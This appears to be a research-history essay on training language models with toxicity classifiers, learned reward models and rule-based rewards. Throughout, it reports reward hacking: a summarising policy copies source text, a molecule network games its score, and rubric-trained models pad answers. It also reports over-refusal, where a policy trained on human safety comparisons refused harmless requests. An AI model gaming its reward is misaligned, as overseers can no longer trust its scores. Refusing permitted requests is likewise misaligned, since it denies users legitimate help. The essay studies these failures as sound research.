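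With 1,024 excerpts, sampling error is under three percentage points. Luck in training is a bigger worry, and the researchers omitted error bars because they had no estimate of how much results varied between runs. The comparison also changes several things at once:

- **The texts.** The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, and the policy was writing fiction. A sentence in which a character weeps with relief is unlike anything in a review of a kettle.
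- **The standard.** Labellers had to consider the moods of the characters and treat offensive text as strongly negative. Nobody had given these instructions to the people who reviewed products.
- **The network.** The reward model started from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, while the classifier was a small transformer with six layers.
- **The examiners.** The labellers who judged the contest came from the same workforce that had supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a policy may have learned the labellers' quirks.

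The winning reward model was also fixed while the policy trained. It had learned from 5,000 human choices, all about text from the original model. A policy trained with continuous labelling won exactly half of its contests against the policy trained with this fixed reward model. The 77% result therefore supports using labels that match the task, but it does not show that a reward has to be updated. A classifier trained on labelled fiction might have closed much of the gap.

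The simulation described earlier, which used the smallest GPT-2 and a perfectly consistent judge, needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices. In the human test, 20,000 choices worked no better than 5,000, but that test only counted wins, whereas the simulation tracked the average score.

### Summaries that copied the article

Ziegler and colleagues' work on summaries shows that a policy can exploit human judgments too. After 60,000 human choices, collected throughout training, the policy had learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It copied selectively, reusing a Reddit post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or a filler such as "ok".

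Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But they preferred summaries that only copied the text's first three sentences to the policy's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked two sets of 30 summaries from each model, the copying policy was accurate in 26 and 29, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human summaries. But accuracy alone would not make people prefer copied sentences to a good human summary. The second explanation is that some labellers were mainly checking whether the summary matched the source, which is quick to do. The paper does not establish how many labellers did this.

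New labels could not have fixed this, because each batch would have contained the same preference. They correct a reward model that misjudges what labellers would choose, but they don't close any gap between those choices and what the researchers intended. Ziegler and colleagues think continuous labelling made the problem worse, because it left them too little time to check the labellers' work.

### A reward model against word overlap

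Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, switched to collecting choices in large batches. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way choices, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

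"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also tested ROUGE, a fixed metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In a method called best-of-n, a model generated n summaries of each post and the one with the highest score was kept. As n rose, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models trained to imitate human-written ones. For summaries from models trained with human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

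*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion with a reward learned from ratings of only 2,500 summaries. Neither result is much evidence about toxicity classifiers, which are closer to reward models than ROUGE is because they learn from human judgments and don't need a reference text.

The reward model had its own bias, toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. In people's judgment, the summaries first improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

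### True reward against learned reward

Measuring that rise and fall in detail would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its score as the true one. They used 90,000 of its 100,000 choices to train smaller reward models, then trained policies with 1.2 billion parameters against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

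With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward under PPO follows

R = d ( α − β ln d ),

where α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.4 and β is 0.15, which are invented values, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence from the start | True reward |
|---|---|
| 7 nats | 0.67 |
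| 28 nats | 0.79 (the peak) |
| 112 nats | 0.49 |
| 207 nats | 0.00 |

At 207 nats, the true reward has fallen back to its level before training. Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α. In the example, lowering β to 0.12 moves the peak true reward to 106 nats and raises it to 1.24. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 choices barely beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did, and its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance.

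In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did no more than stopping training early. At any given KL distance from the initial policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their policies had also already learned to follow instructions, so they were less likely than a plain GPT-2 to drift into gibberish.

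The formula also suggests that collecting new labels during training would help. If people relabeled after every 7 nats and each round gained 0.67, four rounds would gain 2.7, while a single run covering the same distance (d = 10.6) would gain only 0.49. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that includes the amount of preference data. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter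 model as the judge.

None of the toxicity experiments traced such a curve, which would have required human ratings at many stages of training. A fixed classifier is also an imperfect stand-in for readers, so a similar rise and fall is likely. The synthetic set-up can't show failures like the copied summaries, because its judge's scores are correct by definition.

### The case for each

A fixed classifier is cheaper than a learned reward model for anyone who can reuse an existing one. Wulczyn and colleagues collected over a million judgments to label their Wikipedia comments, but later researchers could get such data for free. Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling and cover only one task.

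A classifier with a single narrow purpose is easier to inspect than a reward model. Before using it to train a language model, a researcher can test it on harmless sentences about a gay film festival and see whether it wrongly rates them as toxic. A reward model's score mixes accuracy, tone, length and whatever else influenced the labellers, so an odd score is harder to interpret. Classifiers are not necessarily more repeatable, since a saved reward model gives the same score every time, while Perspective's scores for the same text changed as it was updated.

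Reward models learned from human choices handle context better than fixed classifiers. People comparing replies see the whole conversation and will usually reject a reply that encourages a thief, as one of BlenderBot's did. Their choices also reflect how useful the text is, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

### Rules and preferences together

Sparrow, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter dialogue model, combined the two approaches. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They asked people to try to get the model to break a particular rule and then to say whether it had. They trained a classifier on these answers. It takes the conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that the rule was broken, so a single network covers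 every rule. They trained a separate reward model on people's choices between replies.

Sparrow's training reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, each rescaled to a common range. Training on preferences alone made people prefer its replies more often but also made it break the rules more often. When it was trained with both rewards and the training data included hostile conversations, people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

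Narrow rules also produced better labels than one general question about harm. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 with the narrow rules and 0.37 with the general question. On the same 538 conversations, a classifier given the rules as input had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for one trained only to predict "safe" or "unsafe".

Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those on insults, stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters, which may explain the result. The lack of improvement on insults is notable because toxicity classifiers detect them best.

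### A language model as the classifier

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI avoided most of the labelling by using GPT-4 itself as the classifier. Given a written rubric and no examples, the model sorted each reply into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI used these classes to reward refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, in addition to the reward from human preferences. GPT-4 produced toxic text on 0.73% of RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5, but so much else had changed between the two models that how much the rubric contributed is unknown.

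Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more developed version. A language model estimates the probability of about 20 simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward is

R = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y),

where r is a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φᵢ are those probabilities and the wᵢ are weights. The weights are chosen so that good replies beat bad ones by at least 1 point.

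Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the helpfulness model scores a reply with instructions at 1.4 and a short refusal at 0.3. With a weight of +2 for refusing and −1 for disallowed content, the totals become 0.4 and 2.3, so the refusal now scores well above the instructions. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes. The researchers needed human labels for only 518 replies, which they used to refine the questions put to the grader.

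The alternative was to have experienced annotators compare replies to the same safety prompts. Their first reward model taught the policy to refuse every harmless request in the test. The labels weren't wrong, but only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so refusals scored nearly as well as helpful answers. After adding such examples by hand, Mu and colleagues trained a second model. Researchers who did not know which model had written which reply judged the results:

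| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Plus human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human comparisons was safer but less useful than the one trained with rules. The rule-based method depends on a capable grader, and accuracy on the labelled replies rose from 68% with a small grader to 94% with the largest. The method also suits requirements that can be stated in a sentence. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to something like essay quality, and suggest leaving that to human preferences.

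In effect, this brings back the fixed classifier, with its definition written in plain language. Changing the definition means editing a prompt. By contrast, OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* points out that a change of policy can make old human comparisons useless. OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini. With GPT-5, since superseded, it also changed the goal. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training the model to give the most helpful answer within safety limits. Sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse works badly when the intent is unclear. For example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb.

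### Rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended written criteria from safety to answers in general. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a language model writes a list of requirements for each question, and a judge model compares answers against the list. On a question about whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air was a significant financial venture, the judge rejected an answer that did not explicitly state that it was. Other reward models chose that answer, partly because they mistakenly evaluated the better answer as lacking a date.

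The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes explicit criteria as easier to audit, but warns that a policy can exploit whatever the rubric omits or the judge gets wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of models that learn to pad their answers with filler to satisfy a completeness criterion. It also notes that judging each item separately takes many calls to the judge, which loses the efficiency of a small classifier. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a remedy for such exploitation on medical questions, using language models both to write the rubric's dimensions and to do the judging. People then have no direct part in the reward, and an error that the two models share could go unnoticed.

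Small fixed classifiers remain in use in research. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trains models to stop revealing particular information. One of its rewards is

R = 0.4 F + 0.6 N F,

where F is 1 if the answer contains no forbidden phrase and 0 otherwise, and N is a classifier's estimate that the answer is not a refusal. A clean answer with an N of 0.90 earns 0.94, a clean refusal with an N of 0.05 earns 0.43, and any forbidden phrase reduces the reward to zero. The program rounds N to two decimals because GRPO, the training method, learns from differences within a group of answers. Without rounding, a meaningless gap between 0.9812 and 0.9809 could count as a reason to prefer one answer to another.

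## How much preference training owes to classifier rewards

Judging by the dates and citations, preference training mostly influenced the toxicity experiments, rather than the reverse. The two methods are similar. In both, a program samples text, a neural network scores it, and a KL penalty usually keeps the policy near a reference model. Preference training combined this penalty, which researchers had used to improve computer-written melodies, with a way of learning from human comparisons that others had tried on simulated robots and video games. Most of the toxicity experiments came later and borrowed from that combination.

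### A penalty for composing melodies

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started with a small recurrent network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to an excessively long run of the same note. The researchers wrote a reward based on textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating a motif. They did not trust these rules to define good music, so they kept a frozen copy of the network and trained the new one to maximise

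average reward / c − KL(policy‖frozen copy).

Multiplying by c gives the average reward minus c times the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues later used this objective for language models, writing β for c.

The penalty was older and came from KL control, a branch of control theory. Earlier methods had penalised distance from the policy of the previous training round or from a policy that chose all actions with equal probability. Jaques and colleagues instead penalised distance from a model trained on data, so that the new network would keep what that model had learned.

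The long runs of repeated notes almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the melodies from all three versions of the method to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone forgot nearly everything it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about what they would have if the network chose uniformly at random among its 38 actions.

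A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of letters, showed how easily a model could exploit a reward. The network could score well by writing only the letter N, or a long chain of Cs, which gave an unrealistically high value for one chemical property. The researchers added penalties for such strings, but the trained network still tended to produce simple molecules. Its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, although that score was part of the reward. The researchers suggested that their method could also reduce bias in models, but they didn't test this.

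In 2019 Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots that learned from logged conversations. Users rated the three bots with the penalty between 14.0 and 14.7 on a scale from 5 to 35, and the three without it between 10.6 and 11.9. Most of the rewards came from users' reactions, such as laughter or longer messages, and none measured toxicity.

### Learning from comparisons

The other half of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People chose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and their choices trained a reward model. Jaques and colleagues cited this work as an example of what they wanted to avoid. They argued that asking people for explicit feedback does not scale, and preferred to infer what users liked from how they replied.

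In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined human comparisons with a KL penalty. They wrote that they followed Christiano's team in asking for comparisons and Jaques's two papers in using the penalty. They also showed labellers four texts instead of two and replaced Q-learning with PPO. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, worked on this one too.

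Several researchers from the 2019 paper worked with Stiennon in 2020 to train models to summarise. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same method to a wide range of requests. Their model, InstructGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. They write that their methodology follows the 2019 and 2020 papers.

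InstructGPT's training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on every pair in each ranking. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so ranking yields more comparisons per prompt than a single choice. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

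### Two papers in the same month

The earliest toxicity reward in this history is in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, which appeared in September 2019, the same month as the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Neither paper cites the other, so probably neither was the other's source.

The two lines of work share a researcher, Natasha Jaques, who was first author of both papers on the penalty and joint first author, with Abdelrhman Saleh, of the toxicity paper. But preference training took the penalty from her work on it, and the toxicity experiment gave little reason to adopt it. The published loss for the toxicity bots contains no such term. When Saleh and colleagues had users compare six chatbots, the one trained with the earlier offline method, which included the penalty, came last with 11.2 points out of 28, while their own best bot scored 14.5. This result did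 little to recommend the penalty, though it was not a fair test, because the offline bot had learned from a fixed log while the new ones could practise.

Rewarding a text model with an automatic score also predates both papers. Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2015 onwards that used word overlap with a reference text as the reward for translation and summarisation. They quote a 2017 warning that optimising one such metric can harm text quality, and give this as a reason to learn the reward from people.

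### What the toxicity researchers borrowed

Peng and colleagues write that they replaced the 2019 paper's reward model with a classifier of socially acceptable behaviour. They call that reward model "linear", but only its last layer was linear, and the rest was a full GPT-2. They also dropped PPO and the KL penalty, so they borrowed the general approach more than the algorithm.

Faal and colleagues borrowed much more from preference training. Their adaptive penalty uses Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 formula with a tighter limit on each step, and the sentence listing their PPO settings closely resembles the one in the 2019 paper. They also say their PPO code came from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues had released code for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the size Faal and colleagues trained, so a toxicity researcher in 2022 could start from a working preference-training program and change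 the reward.

Lu and colleagues published Quark in May 2022, after InstructGPT, which they cite as a recent example of PPO at large scale. They credit the 2019 paper for the idea of keeping the trained model close to a reference model. Their PPO baseline is in effect preference training with Perspective in place of the reward model.

By 2023, preference training was the established way to correct a model after pretraining. That year, Korbak and colleagues tested whether some of that correction could happen during pretraining instead.

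| Date | Work | Source of the reward | Main debt to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Jaques and colleagues, melodies | rules of composition | KL control |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | human comparisons | older work on learning rewards from people |
| Mid-2019 | Jaques and colleagues, chatbots | mostly users' reactions | the penalty from 2016 |
| September 2019 | Saleh and colleagues | toxicity and four other scores | earlier dialogue rewards |
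| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | human comparisons | the penalty and the comparisons |
| 2020 | Peng and colleagues | classifier of acceptable behaviour | the plan of the 2019 preference paper |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | human comparisons | the 2019 preference paper |
| February 2022 | Faal and colleagues | toxicity classifier | the adaptive penalty |
| Early 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | human rankings | the preference papers of 2019 and 2020 |
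| May 2022 | Lu and colleagues | Perspective | the penalty, control codes and the Decision Transformer |
| 2023 | Korbak and colleagues | Detoxify | control codes and preference training |

### Toxicity classifiers in InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from the labellers' rankings. The researchers filtered personal information out of the prompts, but they don't describe a toxicity filter. They dealt with harmful text mainly through their choice of labellers. They used a screening test to find applicants who were good at spotting potentially harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. During evaluation, labellers also marked whether an answer insulted a protected group or contained sexual or violent material.

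Ouyang and colleagues used a toxicity classifier only to evaluate InstructGPT. They ran the models on RealToxicityPrompts and had both Perspective and people judge the output. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This improvement is small compared with Quark's, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

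The InstructGPT conference paper discusses learning from human feedback and reducing harm separately in its related work. Under human feedback, it lists the preference papers and says that research on dialogue, including the 2019 chatbots, influenced them. The paragraph on reducing harm mentions filtering pretraining data, fine-tuning on small sets of carefully chosen text, and Xu and colleagues' work on a safer BlenderBot. Neither discussion cites the papers by Saleh, Peng or Faal. Faal's paper came out only weeks before InstructGPT, so its absence means little, but the other two had been available for years.

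Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar project, which Ouyang and colleagues call concurrent with their own. Its reward also came from a model of human choices. For the harmlessness data, crowd-workers tried to provoke bad replies and compared the replies they got.

Toxicity research gave preference training part of its motivation and one of its tests, but apparently not its training method. The InstructGPT paper opens by listing toxic text among the faults to be corrected, citing Gehman and colleagues' measurements of it, and later uses the same benchmark to check progress.

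### Ancestor, parallel line or test bed

The toxicity experiments seem to have come too late to be a direct ancestor of preference training, since Saleh and colleagues knew of no toxicity reward for language models before September 2019. The evidence for a connection is Natasha Jaques's work, the nearly identical algorithms, and the dialogue research that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The case for descent is stronger for automatic rewards in general. Researchers developed the penalty while training models to compose melodies, using hand-written rules of composition as the reward, because they knew those rules were incomplete. In that sense, preference training descends from work with fixed rewards.

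In 2019, preference training and training against toxicity classifiers were parallel lines of work that shared tools. Researchers in both wanted to correct a pretrained model with a score they could not differentiate, and both drew on the same literature about reinforcement learning for text. From 2020, most of the borrowing recorded in the papers was by toxicity researchers from preference training.

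The case for using classifiers as a test bed is that they cost less than human labellers. A classifier can score millions of texts, so researchers can repeat an experiment or change one part of it at a time. Ziegler and colleagues ran each setting of their sentiment classifier experiments with five random seeds, which would have cost far more with human labellers. Lu and colleagues' tests of Quark's parts and Korbak and colleagues' comparison of six objectives would also have been very expensive with human labels.

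Wu and colleagues' comparison of sentence-level and whole-text rewards fits this account especially well, because they ran it with Perspective as part of a study of human feedback. But researchers can use toxicity as a test bed without influencing how companies train their models. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how policies exploit a reward model, they judged the outputs with a larger reward model, not a toxicity classifier. A toxicity reward would have suited that purpose poorly, because GPT-2 already scores so close to the maximum before fine-tuning.

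Many of the warnings readers now associate with these experiments had also been published by the end of 2019. The work on melodies, molecules, chatbots and review sentiment had shown that models exploit simple rewards and that training on a reward alone can destroy what a model learned from data. Dixon and colleagues had shown that toxicity classifiers give harmless comments that mention minorities toxicity scores that are too high.

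Evidence about the language models themselves came later, including from the two 2021 studies of how detoxification affects text by or about minorities. Neither study used reinforcement learning.

The conditional training that Korbak and colleagues tested has a clearer successor in a commercial product, since Google put toxicity tokens into PaLM 2's pretraining data. But this method descends from control codes and changes the model before preference training begins.
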